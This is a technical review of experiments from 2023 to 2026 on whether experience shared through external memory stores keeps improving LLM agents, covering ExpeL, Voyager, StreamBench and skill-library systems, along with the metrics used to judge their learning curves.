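# Does experience shared among AI agents keep compounding? The experimental evidence, 2023–2026

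## What it means for shared experience to compound, and how it is measured

An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps to finish a task, using tools or acting in an environment. Most agents keep nothing they learn from one task to the next, because their weights don't change after training and each task's context is discarded when it ends. Since 2023, researchers have been giving agents an external store, a collection of text or code that an agent adds to after a run (one attempt at one task) and reads from before the next. When several agents share a store, each can use the others' experience.

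Shared experience compounds when better entries lead to better runs, which in turn leave better entries. This is plausible because text is easy to store and copy, but whether it happens is an empirical question. The answer depends on what counts as a gain and on which curve the experimenter plots.

### How one agent's run ends up in another agent's prompt

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agent memory, splits the cycle into search, synthesis and evolution. In the search step, a retriever R takes the new task x and the memory store M and picks out the entries that look relevant, R(M, x). Typically, an encoder model turns the task and every stored entry into vectors, and the retriever returns the k entries whose vectors are closest to the task's. *Evo-Memory* sets k to 4 by default. The system then builds a prompt C from the task and those entries, and the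 model F produces its output, F(C). In the benchmark's template for interactive tasks, the prompt lists each retrieved run's goal, its actions in order and whether it succeeded, followed by the current task.

After the run, the system composes a new entry m from the task, the output and some feedback, often just "correct" or "incorrect". An update rule U then produces the next store, U(M, m). The simplest rule appends every entry. Others use a filter to select which runs to add, or have a model merge and rewrite existing entries (consolidation).

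In this cycle, one agent can read an entry that another agent wrote. Pooling means letting several agents write to and read from one store. It changes only where the contents of M come from.

With k fixed at 4, the agent reads four entries whether the store holds forty or forty thousand. A bigger store can therefore help only if the agent retrieves four better ones, for instance because the store now includes a run on a kind of task it used to lack. It can do harm if a poor entry displaces a good one because it resembles the task more closely.

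### One potato, three kinds of entry

In one task from a text-based household simulator, an agent must put a hot potato on the countertop. The agent opens cabinet 1 and finds a pan, opens the fridge and finds the potato, takes it to the microwave, heats it, walks to the countertop and puts it down.

If the system saves all of that step by step, with every observation and the final outcome, the entry is a trajectory. If a model reads the trajectory and writes "look for food in the fridge before the cabinets, and heat it before carrying it to its destination", the entry is a lesson. A skill is a procedure with parameters, such as heat_and_place(food, destination), which finds the food, takes it, heats it in the microwave, and puts it down at the destination.

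Now another agent has to put a hot apple on the dining table. The skill fits almost perfectly, since the agent only has to fill in two names. The lesson also helps and adds just one sentence to the prompt. The trajectory helps too, but the agent must read all of it and spot the analogy. If the next task in that kitchen requires a pan, though, only the trajectory records that there was one in cabinet 1. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) argues for raw storage because extraction keeps what looked useful for the old task and drops what a different task might have needed. Raw storage takes up more space, and agents must read more each time they use it. Some systems store both raw and extracted experience. ExpeL, an early agent, saves successful trajectories alongside rules that a model has drawn from them.

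### Four shapes of gain

Let S(n) be the share of held-out tasks that the agent completes when the store holds n runs. Held-out tasks are test tasks that contributed nothing to the store. S(0) is then the no-memory baseline, the same agent on the same tasks with an empty store, and the gain from experience is

G(n) = S(n) − S(0).

A single value of G shows whether the store helps, but compounding depends on how G changes as n grows. The examples below illustrate four shapes this change can take, using invented numbers in percentage points.

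| Shape | G(100) | G(200) | G(300) | G(400) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict compounding | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Rising, with shrinking gains | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
| Plateau | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reversal | 12 | 15 | 6 | −4 |

In the strict sense, experience compounds only if each added run helps at least as much as the one before. People also use the word more loosely for the second row, where the store keeps helping but each hundred runs adds less than the last. The strictly compounding store is the worst of the four at 100 runs, so an experiment that stops early could easily rank them in the wrong order.

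Shrinking gains have a decent theoretical basis. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) considers a simple case where each task needs one piece of knowledge, and demand for the i-th most popular piece falls as i^(−s), with s greater than 1. If the store holds the K most popular pieces, the share of tasks it cannot help with is proportional to K^(−(s−1)). With s = 2, doubling the store halves that share, say from 20% to 10% to 5%, so the share it can help with keeps rising, but by less with each doubling. The paper's broader scaling law, built around this case, is a hypothesis, and the plots illustrating it are synthetic.

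The same paper does report a measured reversal, in which stored experience first helped and then hurt. The experimenters ran Mem0, an off-the-shelf memory system, on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and repeatedly tested it on the same fifty questions from IdeaBench, a benchmark for generating research ideas. After 64 training dialogues, the store raised the score by 7.10 points compared with a memoryless reset. After 128 it lowered the score by 10.43 points, and after 256 by 13.93. The store never came near its size limit, so forced deletion cannot explain the fall. When the experimenters pooled these results with a second set of runs, the early gain shrank to 3.18 points while the final loss was still 11.60, so the harm looks more robust than the benefit. However, the stored material was dialogue, and agents acting in an environment may behave differently.

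A positive G does not by itself show learning, because a longer prompt or more thinking by the model can also raise the score. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends control conditions with the full raw history, with a fixed reference collection and with matched computation. In their simulated trading benchmark, described in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) freeze the store at six checkpoints and test a read-only copy on held-out episodes. They compare the agent with one that never updates and with itself when the store is switched off. If switching the store off doesn't change the score, the entries were not producing the gain.

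A curve can also appear to plateau because of the test's ceiling or because of noise. No success rate can exceed 100%, so every such curve must flatten eventually. If an agent levels off at 95%, its store may still be improving in ways the test can no longer detect. Levelling off at 60% is more informative because the test still has room to show improvement. Noise can also hide gains. On 134 test tasks with a true success rate of 80%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a study of that size could miss a real gain of 3 points between two checkpoints.

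### The same results under four curves

Papers on agent memory plot different quantities against experience, and the choice of quantity can change the apparent shape of the curve. Suppose an agent works through six tasks of equal difficulty. It attempts each task ten times with its memory store frozen, then writes one of those runs to the store. Each task is tested before any of its runs enter the store, so each success rate is also a held-out score.

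| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in the store | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Held-out score S(n) | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Running mean | 40% | 50% | 60% | 65% | 66% | 63% |
| Cumulative gain (extra successes) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Best so far | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

By the held-out score, the store has lost three quarters of its peak benefit by the sixth task. The running mean averages all results so far, so it is still rising at task 5, when performance has already dropped ten points. Its later dip is small enough that a reader would probably call it a plateau.

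The running mean can also make a single early gain look like slow, steady learning. If one stored run lifts the success rate from 40% to 60% after the first task and nothing afterwards adds anything, the running mean reaches 50% after two tasks, 58% after ten and 59.8% after a hundred. In *StreamBench*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) score agents by the mean over the whole sequence, which is a sensible measure of total service to users but a poor guide to how performance changes along the way. Wei and colleagues caption their own rolling averages "not learning curves" and use them to compare two methods on the same order of tasks.

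Cumulative gain counts successes beyond what the no-memory baseline would have produced. It rises as long as the store helps, and its slope shows whether the benefit is growing, steady or shrinking. The best-so-far curve tracks the best result to date, so it cannot fall. It suits work where the agent may keep its best product and discard the rest, such as a program that it keeps revising, but it does not show whether the current store is better than last week's.

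On a logarithmic horizontal axis, a straight rising line means equal gains each time the number of runs doubles, so each additional run adds less. At 5 points per doubling, runs between the 10th and the 20th add an average of half a point each, and runs between the 320th and the 640th add about 0.016 points each.

### Voyager, the early success

Much of the early optimism about growing stores of experience goes back to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 proposed its own tasks, wrote a program for each one and revised it until a second GPT-4 instance judged the task complete. Voyager then stored the program in a skill library, indexed by a vector of its description, and retrieved the five most relevant skills for each new task. Later programs could call earlier ones, which the paper says "compounds the agent's abilities rapidly".

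Voyager's main plot counts distinct items cumulatively, so its curve could not have gone down. The agent discovered 63 items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents, and its curve was still rising, whereas the version without a library tended to plateau in the later stages. These results seemed to show experience compounding, but Minecraft's progression from wooden tools to diamond ones rewards this kind of building on earlier work. The library was also only one of several components, and replacing the self-proposed sequence of tasks with a random one reduced the item count by 93%.

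Voyager's test on unseen tasks comes closer to measuring G(n). In a fresh world, the agent completed all twelve attempts at four new tasks with its full library, and eleven of the twelve without it. That left little room for the success rate to rise, but the library did make the agent faster, cutting the rounds of prompting per task by between a fifth and a half. Because the test compares one full library with none, using one agent and three trials per task, it gives only a single point on the curve and can't show the curve's shape. Voyager used 2023 models and is now mostly of historical interest, though the idea of an ever-growing library persists.

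### The benchmarks that recur

The potato task comes from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text version of a visual household simulator. The agent reads a description of a room and its furniture, receives a goal and types commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses ten commands, including "go to", "open", "heat" and "clean". The benchmark has six task types, with 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones. Having only six types makes experience easy to reuse, because almost any successful heating run shows how to do the next one. Wei and colleagues found that their best memory method helped more on datasets whose tasks were more similar to each other (a correlation of 0.72 with one model and 0.56 with another). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that method already completed 92% of the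 134 unfamiliar-room tasks, so further experience could fix only about eleven failures.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 written instructions, such as a request for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rain, have soft soles and cost under 90 dollars. The agent searches, clicks through pages and buys something. The benchmark has two measures that are easily confused. The task score gives partial credit for each requirement met, so the right sneakers in the wrong colour score 0.75. The success rate counts only purchases that meet every requirement, so those sneakers count as a failure. A store of shared experience could therefore raise the task score for a long time without changing the success rate. Human experts had a task score of 82.1 and a success rate of 59.6%.

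*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) tests question answering with 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In one setting, the system receives ten articles, two of which are relevant, and in the other it must find the articles itself (*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, 2020). The answer to one question seldom helps with another, so the experience that can carry over is mostly method, such as how to search or how to phrase an answer. Results from Wu and colleagues are consistent with this. Averaged over three models, a growing store of correct answers raised accuracy from 48.5% to 54.8%, but accuracy was already 53.1% with a handful of fixed examples in the prompt.

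ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles on small grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so a stored solution rarely works in full on another puzzle, though parts of it might, such as finding the largest shape or completing a symmetry. ARC-AGI now has several versions, and the third replaces the static grids with interactive games. Scores on different versions are not comparable.

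### Two fair ways to test pooling

Suppose K agents share a store and each performs m runs. One fair comparison gives a lone agent m runs too, which measures what an agent gains by joining the group. The group's store then holds K times as many runs, so the group should do better whenever S(n) is still rising between m and K × m. The other comparison gives the lone agent K × m runs, so both stores reflect the same amount of work. If the group still does better, the cause must be something other than the number of runs, perhaps their variety. Agents working in parallel are at a slight disadvantage here because they cannot read each other's unfinished runs.

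The two comparisons can give opposite impressions of one experiment. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, ten agents with a shared store reached a success rate of 0.62 on HotpotQA after 50 questions each. A lone agent also reached 0.62, after 500 questions. Per agent, sharing cut the work tenfold. Per run, it gained nothing. (The success rate is a running mean, and the same fifty questions come round again and again, so neither figure is a held-out score.)

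Wu and colleagues ran the equal-total comparison with three models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. The models took turns on a single stream of tasks and saved their correct answers to a shared store, so the group made as many attempts in total as each model made alone. On 1,764 medical diagnosis cases, the group scored 83.5%, against 66.2%, 69.5% and 76.0% for the three models alone. This is a large effect, but it comes from the most favourable of the seven datasets. The group beat the average of the three solo scores on all seven datasets but beat the best solo model on only two.

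Even the diagnosis result may come more from mixing models than from pooling experience. GPT-3.5 Turbo diagnosed acute rhinosinusitis well but did badly on the chronic form, which Claude 3 Haiku could diagnose. Each model's correct answers therefore filled gaps in the others' experience. Copies of a single model could fill fewer of each other's gaps.

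## Ten agents writing to one memory: the shared ExpeL experiment

The ten agents in the 2026 paper that argues for raw storage were extended versions of ExpeL. They were probably copies of a single model, which is a hard case for pooling experience.

### How ExpeL turns practice into rules

In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) compare their agent to a student who practises for an exam and then sits it once. During practice, the agent works through a set of training tasks, writing down its reasoning as it acts. When it fails a task, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again with that reflection in its prompt, up to three more times. Every trajectory goes into the store, including the failures.

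GPT-4 then reads the stored trajectories and builds a list of rules from scratch. It either compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task to find what made the difference, or looks for common patterns in a batch of successes on different tasks. After each reading it can add a rule, or edit, upvote or downvote an existing one. A new rule starts with a count of two. An upvote or an edit adds one, a downvote subtracts one, and the system deletes any rule that reaches zero. Later readings can therefore remove a bad rule drawn from one lucky run.

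One of the HotpotQA rules is to look again at earlier search results when new searches keep failing. Agents with this rule sometimes worked out the answer from an earlier result on questions where agents without it had given up and answered "Unknown".

At test time, the system puts the whole list of rules into the prompt, along with the successful trajectories whose tasks most resemble the new one (up to six for HotpotQA and two for ALFWorld). The agent never sees the failed trajectories at this stage, so they can help only through the rules.

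With GPT-3.5 Turbo taking the actions, ExpeL raised the success rate on held-out tasks from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. Rules alone did better than trajectories alone on HotpotQA (36% against 31%), but trajectories alone did better on ALFWorld (55% against 50%). On ALFWorld's heating tasks, rules alone reached 12%, about the same as the 13% for the agent without a store, while trajectories alone reached 43%. These subgroups are small, since the 134 tasks divide into six types, but the gap is large and makes sense because a heating task depends on getting an exact sequence of commands right.

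Zhao and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which stored successes the agent saw. When they replaced the most similar trajectories with random ones, the ALFWorld score fell from 59% to 42.5%, so the benefit didn't come simply from a longer prompt. The absolute scores are out of date because they come from mid-2023 models, but later experiments often use the method as a starting point or a baseline.

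### Ten agents, fifty questions each

In the pooling experiment, all ten agents answered the same 50 HotpotQA questions, each in its own shuffled order. In each of the 50 rounds, every agent answered one question, and the agents shared their successful trajectories and the rules extracted from them. The last agent to answer in a round could draw on all earlier rounds and on what the other nine had just done.

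The lone agent answered each of the 50 questions ten times, for 500 answers in total, in a sequence that interleaved the ten shuffled orders. Both versions finished with an average success rate of 0.62 over eight repetitions.

The number of earlier runs in the store explains the match. In round r, the last agent can draw on 10r − 1 earlier runs, while a lone agent on its nth question can draw on n − 1. By the end of the experiment, both have 499.

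This gives a one-for-one exchange rate between agents and time: a run by a colleague was worth about as much as a run of one's own, and pooling showed no higher ceiling. If a question takes five minutes, 500 questions take a lone agent almost 42 hours, while ten agents working side by side need a little over four. The number of runs is the same, and so, roughly, is the bill. (AgentRxiv, which lets automated research laboratories working in parallel read each other's papers, raises the same question of speed against total work.)

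### How much the tie can show

The tie was close to inevitable. The last agent could use the other nine agents' runs from the same round, so the agents effectively took turns. If they all ran on the same model, as the design suggests, ten agents taking turns with one store are nearly the same process as one agent answering 500 questions in the interleaved order, with only the labels on the runs differing.

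The two success rates also average over nearly the same amounts of experience. The last agent had a mean of 254 earlier runs to draw on across its 50 questions, and the lone agent had a mean of 249.5 across its 500. The scores would have been about equal even if the store had been useless, because both would have stayed at the no-memory baseline. The lone agent's slow climb suggests that the store helped, since that agent took 500 questions to reach a rate that the group reached in 50 rounds.

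Even that climb may have little to do with learning how to answer questions, because there were only 50 different questions and the other agents had soon answered most of them. If each agent takes the questions in a random order, the chance that at least one of the other nine has already seen the last agent's current question is 1 − (1 − r/50)^9, where r is the number of questions each of the nine has seen so far.

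| Round | Earlier runs available to the last agent | Earlier runs available to an agent with a private store | Chance that another agent has already met the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 17% |
| 5 | 49 | 4 | 61% |
| 10 | 99 | 9 | 87% |
| 25 | 249 | 24 | 99.8% |
| 50 | 499 | 49 | 100% |

ExpeL retrieves successful trajectories from the tasks most similar to the new one, so a repeated question can bring up its own earlier trajectory. A successful HotpotQA trajectory ends with the correct answer, and Zhao and colleagues note that an agent repeating a task only has to imitate the stored success closely. The description of the pooling experiment includes no rule against retrieving a trajectory for the identical question, so by the tenth round the agents may have been largely copying stored answers. That is still useful in an office where many people ask the same things, but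 it is a much weaker result than agents teaching each other to research.

The success rate is a running mean, so 0.62 isn't a ceiling for either arm. The lone agent's average reached 0.62 only at the end, so its later runs must have succeeded more often than that. It is unknown where the two arms would have levelled off, or whether they would have reached the same rate.

Plotting only the last agent in each round slightly overstates the group's performance. In round 1, the first agent starts with an empty store, while the last can read nine runs. If all ten worked at once, none could read the others' current runs, and each would enter the final round with 490 earlier runs instead of the 499 available to the last agent. The difference would matter in the first few rounds but hardly at all by the end. However, the time saving depends on agents working simultaneously, which the experiment doesn't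 test because they take turns.

The authors work for a maker of memory storage, and the paper calls for denser, larger storage devices. That doesn't cast doubt on the numbers, but the experiment is a simple demonstration in support of a position and deserves limited weight. A stronger experiment would give each arm 500 different practice questions, freeze both memory stores and test them on questions neither had seen.

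### What two earlier experiments compared

The idea of pooling goes back at least to Gao and Zhang's *Memory Sharing for Large Language Model based Agents* (2024), which set up nine agents in three fields: poetry, logic puzzles and planning. (Their 2026 revision calls the framework INMS.) These agents give a single answer instead of acting over several steps, and the store holds prompts paired with their answers. A language model grades every new pair against a rubric, and pairs that score above a threshold enter the store. The system also trains its retriever on each new entry, so the retriever improves along with the store.

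The experiment mainly compared answers written with no retrieved entries to answers written with one, two or three. BERTScore measured how closely each answer resembled a reference text. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, retrieving three entries instead of none raised the score from 0.45 to 0.71 for travel plans and from 0.50 to 0.87 for limericks, but by only 0.05 for sonnets.

The limerick result is less impressive than it looks. Two limericks printed in the paper, one about a star and one about a mirror, share three of their five lines word for word. If the rest of the collection follows the same template, an agent can score highly by copying it from the shared memory. Before the agents wrote anything, the experimenters had also loaded the memory with ready-made questions and answers amounting to a fifth of the full dataset, so part of the gain may come from those.

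More importantly, these results don't isolate the effect of pooling, because Gao and Zhang had no arm in which an agent kept a private memory built from the same total number of runs. The results show that retrieved examples help, which would also be true of an agent reading its own notes.

When all nine agents shared one store instead of one store per field, the scores with GPT-3.5 Turbo fell for seven agents and stayed the same for two. The limerick score dropped from 0.87 to 0.60. The combined store also used a different grading rubric, so the mixing may not be the only cause, but the drop fits the way retrieval works. A fitness plan is little help to an agent writing poetry, and because the prompt holds only three entries, one irrelevant entry takes up a third of the space.

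Wu and colleagues did match the total number of runs when they pooled three different models in *StreamBench*. They also ran a test on the medical diagnosis cases that helps separate the value of storing answers from several models from the value of storing good answers. The three models still took turns answering, but only one chosen model's correct answers went into the store. That model attempted every case in the background, so the store drew on the same number of attempts as before.

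| Whose correct answers filled the store | Score when the three models took turns |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 72.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.5% |
| All three | 83.5% |

The group's accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote to the memory. With Claude 3 Haiku as the only writer, the group scored within two points of the fully pooled result, a gap that could be due to chance. Claude 3 Haiku scored 76.0% when working alone from its own answers. If it did about as well on its third of the cases here, the other two models must have averaged around 84% with Claude's examples, compared with 66% and 70% with their own. So most of the large gain on diagnosis seems to have come from giving the weaker models better examples. Pooling still has a practical advantage, because nobody has to know in advance which model will write the best examples.

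Wu and colleagues also tested pooling on 1,500 HotpotQA questions, using each question only once so that no agent could look up an earlier answer to it. The pooled group scored 55.2%, against an average of 54.8% for the three models alone and 57.2% for the best of them. At equal total runs, the pool gained only 0.4 points over the average, even though mixing different models should have favoured it.

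## How far a growing store of successful runs keeps helping

Agents that share a store fill it faster than a lone agent can, so the value of sharing depends on how much the later runs still add. The simplest way to measure this is to test one agent repeatedly as its store grows. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) did this in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They used separate training and test tasks, which the ten-agent experiment did not.

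### An agent that copies its own successes

The agent runs on GPT-4o-mini and starts with a few human-provided example runs, then works through a list of training tasks. The system stores the trajectory of each successful run and discards failed runs, because an agent can imitate a successful run from start to finish, while the good steps in a failed run would first have to be separated from the bad ones.

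This agent searches the store again before every decision, whereas ExpeL chooses its examples once per task. It first drafts a plan, using stored runs with similar goals. At each later step, it writes a line of reasoning, finds the runs whose goal, plan and reasoning are closest to its own, and reads about five steps around the best-matching moment in each. An agent looking for a potato can therefore read how earlier runs searched a kitchen and, once it has the potato, how they used the microwave.

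Sarukkai and colleagues tested the agent on ALFWorld, InterCode-SQL and Wordcraft. In InterCode-SQL, the agent explores a database and writes a query to answer a question. Wordcraft is a puzzle game about combining elements to make new ones. The scores below are averages over five trials on held-out tasks.

| | Training tasks | Human examples only | With all successful runs added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
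| ALFWorld | 3,500 | 73% | 89% |
| InterCode-SQL | 800 | 75% | 79% |
| Wordcraft | 4,000 | 55% | 64% |

On ALFWorld, the store of successful runs raised the score about as much as switching to the stronger GPT-4o, which reached 88% with only the human examples.

### Most of the gain comes early

On all three benchmarks, scores rise quickly and then flatten, with most of the improvement in the first quarter of the training tasks. The pattern is clearest on ALFWorld, where the first 100 tasks raised the agent's score by about 11 points, to 84%, and the remaining 3,400 added five more. On average, each later task added about a seventy-fifth as much as each of the first 100.

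The test's ceiling doesn't explain this. Given five attempts at each test task, the agent with only human examples solved 96% of them at least once, so an agent that solved 89% still had failures it could fix.

Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the slowdown to dilution. The agent reads six examples per decision on ALFWorld, so if it used all entries equally, each would appear in 6% of decisions with 100 entries in the store and in 0.2% with 3,000. The score could still rise if new entries were much better matches than the ones they displaced. But ALFWorld has only six types of task, and the 18 human examples already included three of each. By the hundredth task, a new run probably looked much like one already in the store.

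Scores fluctuated more in individual trials than in the averages, and sometimes fell after new trajectories were added, even though all of those trajectories had succeeded. A run can succeed by luck despite a bad decision, and an agent that retrieves that run may copy the decision and fail.

### Five identical trials, five different stores

The five trials used the same tasks and procedure, but their curves diverged noticeably, especially on InterCode-SQL. The reported spread in the final averages is ±1 point on ALFWorld and InterCode-SQL and ±3 on Wordcraft. A 1-point spread is small compared with the 16-point gain on ALFWorld but matters more for the 4-point gain on InterCode-SQL.

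The divergence starts by chance, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, and it grows as each agent copies its own earlier runs. Suppose that in one trial the agent's first successful database run begins by listing every table, while in another the agent guesses a column name and happens to be right. Each agent retrieves its own run for the next similar question and tends to repeat the approach, and each success adds another example to its store. After a few hundred tasks, one store is full of runs that checked the tables first, while the other is full of guesses that happened to be right.

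The starting examples matter for the same reason. In a further Wordcraft test, an agent that began with an empty store kept improving as it gathered successful runs, but after 4,000 tasks it still hadn't caught up with the version that began with a handful of human examples.

Compounding depends on this kind of feedback. The feedback did occur in these trials, but it spread bad habits as readily as good ones, and improvement still leveled off.

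### Two ways to repair a store

The first repair copies whole stores. Five agents go through the same training tasks, each with its own store. After 10 tasks, then after 20, 40, 80 and so on, the system compares their success rates since the previous checkpoint and overwrites the worst store with a copy of the best. The agents then continue separately. Copying whole stores preserves combinations of entries that work well together, but the early comparisons are very noisy. Over ten tasks, the measured success rate of an agent with a true rate of 80% has a standard error of about 13 points, so the first copy may well overwrite the wrong store. Sarukkai and colleagues saw occasional dips in performance at small store sizes and attributed them to this noise.

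The second repair works on single entries. It scores each trajectory τ by how well the agent did when it retrieved that trajectory:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

Both sums run over the training tasks in which the agent retrieved τ. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task i and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times it retrieved τ during that task.

Suppose two agents solve the same training task, and one stores trajectory A while the other stores trajectory B in a separate store. Each agent later retrieves its own trajectory during three more tasks and succeeds at the first and third.

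| | Retrievals in task 1 (success) | Retrievals in task 2 (failure) | Retrievals in task 3 (success) | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| Trajectory B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

Both trajectories would score two out of three on a plain count of successful tasks, but B has a lower Q because the agent relied on it mostly in the task it failed. A trajectory that the agent has retrieved in fewer than three tasks gets the average success rate instead, say 0.8, which would place it between A and B. The system then builds one combined store by taking, for each training task, the successful trajectory with the highest Q from any of the five stores.

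Q is only a correlation. The agent reads several examples at once, so a poor one can score well because the others were good, and a trajectory retrieved mostly for easy tasks will score higher than it should. Choosing between runs of the same training task reduces the second problem, since those runs should be retrieved in similar situations. Sarukkai and colleagues also built a store from the lowest-scoring successful run for each task. It did worse than the best-entry store at every size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, and at smaller sizes on InterCode-SQL, so Q does reflect real differences in quality.

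| How the system built the store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every successful run | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Best store copied over worst | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| Best entry for each task | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Both repairs | 93% | 82% | 69% |

The agent reached 93% on ALFWorld, with a spread of ±3, only when both repairs were used, and it solved about five more of the 134 test tasks than it did with the uncurated store. The Wordcraft result is more striking because picking the best entry for each task added eight points, almost as much as the nine the agent had gained from working through 4,000 tasks.

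The repairs use no extra training tasks, but they need five times as many runs because five agents attempt every task. After only 100 ALFWorld tasks, the store with both repairs scored 81%, lower than the uncurated store's 84%, perhaps because the system had too little evidence to judge entries.

The best-entry store also pools runs from five agents, with a filter that admits one run per task. Comparing it with the worst entries shows that selection matters, but not how much better the selected store is than an unselected pool. To measure that, one could compare it with a store that takes a random successful run for each task from the same five agents.

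### Ten thousand runs, produced by a larger model

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested bigger stores in *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents*. Their agents look at screenshots and operate websites by clicking and typing. A written summary of a run can omit the size and position of a button, so an encoder instead compresses each run into eight vectors that go straight into the agent's input. The researchers trained part of this encoder but kept the agent's own model fixed.

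An agent using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, retrieved ten past runs from the store for each task. As the store grew from 500 to 10,000 runs, the agent's success rate on Google Maps tasks rose from 31.7% to 53.7%, compared with 16.7% without memory. ReasoningBank, a system that stores written lessons, gained less than half as much from the same growth in the pool of runs.

Going from 500 to 10,000 trajectories takes 4.3 doublings, so the 22-point gain averages 5.1 points per doubling. The team collected 188,451 trajectories for $1,972, or about a cent each, so the extra 9,500 cost roughly $100.

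However, these runs came from a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, rather than from the agent's own practice. Another model made up the tasks, and a judging model kept the runs that looked successful. GPT-4o checked a sample of 100 and put the accuracy at 91.3%, so perhaps one stored "success" in eleven was really a failure.

Even so, the 7B model with memory solved 53.7% of the Google Maps tasks, while the 32B model without memory solved only 29.3%. This is possible because the filter keeps the larger model's successes and removes most of its failures. When the 32B model used the same store, which held its own filtered runs, it solved 61.0%. That is much closer to an agent learning from itself, but the comparison uses only the 10,000-run store, so it doesn't show how performance changes as the store grows.

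The Google Maps test was also small. The scores at 500 and 10,000 trajectories match 13 and 22 successes out of 41 tasks, so each task was probably worth 2.4 points. A rise of nine tasks is hard to attribute to luck, but the test is too small to reveal much about the exact shape of the curve between those two points.

### Three points on a curve, and then five

*Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for GUI Agents* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that organises trajectories into a graph. Each node holds a short strategy, tags such as "search" or "filter", and the eight vectors. Nodes that share tags are linked. When a new trajectory arrives, a judging model decides whether to add it, merge it into an existing node or use it to replace one. The agent retrieves five nodes that resemble its task and five of their neighbours.

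On Amazon shopping tasks, the agent scored 19.5% with 500 trajectories, 31.7% with 1,000 and 63.4% with 8,000. The first doubling added 12.2 points and the next three added an average of 10.6 each, so the gain per doubling looks almost steady. But the gain per trajectory fell sharply, from 0.024 points for each of the first 500 extra trajectories to 0.0045 for each of the next 7,000.

But Zhu and colleagues also measured the store at 2,000 and 5,000 trajectories, and those two results change the picture.

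| Growth of the store | Amazon score | Gain per doubling | Gain per 1,000 added trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 to 1,000 | 19.5% to 31.7% | 12.2 | 24.4 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 31.7% to 63.4% | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| 2,000 to 5,000 | 63.4% to 65.9% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 65.9% to 63.4% | −3.7 | −0.8 |

All of the lasting improvement came before 2,000 trajectories. Each added run helped more in the second step than in the first, so the gains compounded in the strict sense, but only for that step. Then they almost stopped. The last two changes are probably a single task each, in opposite directions, since these scores also match a test of 41 tasks. This looks like a plateau, with no sign of a real decline.

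On Google Maps, the scores at the same five sizes were 31.7%, 46.3%, 51.2%, 51.2% and 56.1%, which is closer to a slow, continuing rise. On the recipe site AllRecipes, they rose from 11.1% to 20.0%, again with the highest score at the largest size. Saying only that "performance improves with memory size" would miss how much the curves differ between sites.

The mixture of sources may explain some of this. The main store of 2,883 successful trajectories combined human demonstrations, an existing dataset of curated runs, and runs by Zhu and colleagues' own agent. To build larger stores, the team added trajectories from Wu, Zhou and colleagues' automated pipeline. The larger stores therefore differ from the smaller ones in source as well as size, and the Amazon plateau might mean that the added runs were less useful for shopping than more runs of the earlier kind would have been.

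### When a store runs out of new things to hold

MACLA, the system in *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2026), stores skills instead of trajectories. It uses a fixed Llama-2-7B model to cut each run into subtasks and write a procedure for each one, with the conditions for using it, the actions and the expected result. If a new procedure is very similar to an existing one, the system merges them. It also counts how often each procedure succeeds and fails. When the store is full, it deletes the procedures that score worst on reliability and on how often and how recently the agent used them.

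From 2,851 ALFWorld trajectories, the system extracted 187 distinct procedures. Forouzandeh and colleagues then varied the maximum number it could keep.

| Maximum number of procedures | Number actually stored | Success on unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 25 | 64.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 74.2% |
| 100 | 98 | 85.6% |
| 150 | 143 | 88.7% |
| 200 | 187 | 90.3% |
| 300 | 203 | 90.1% |

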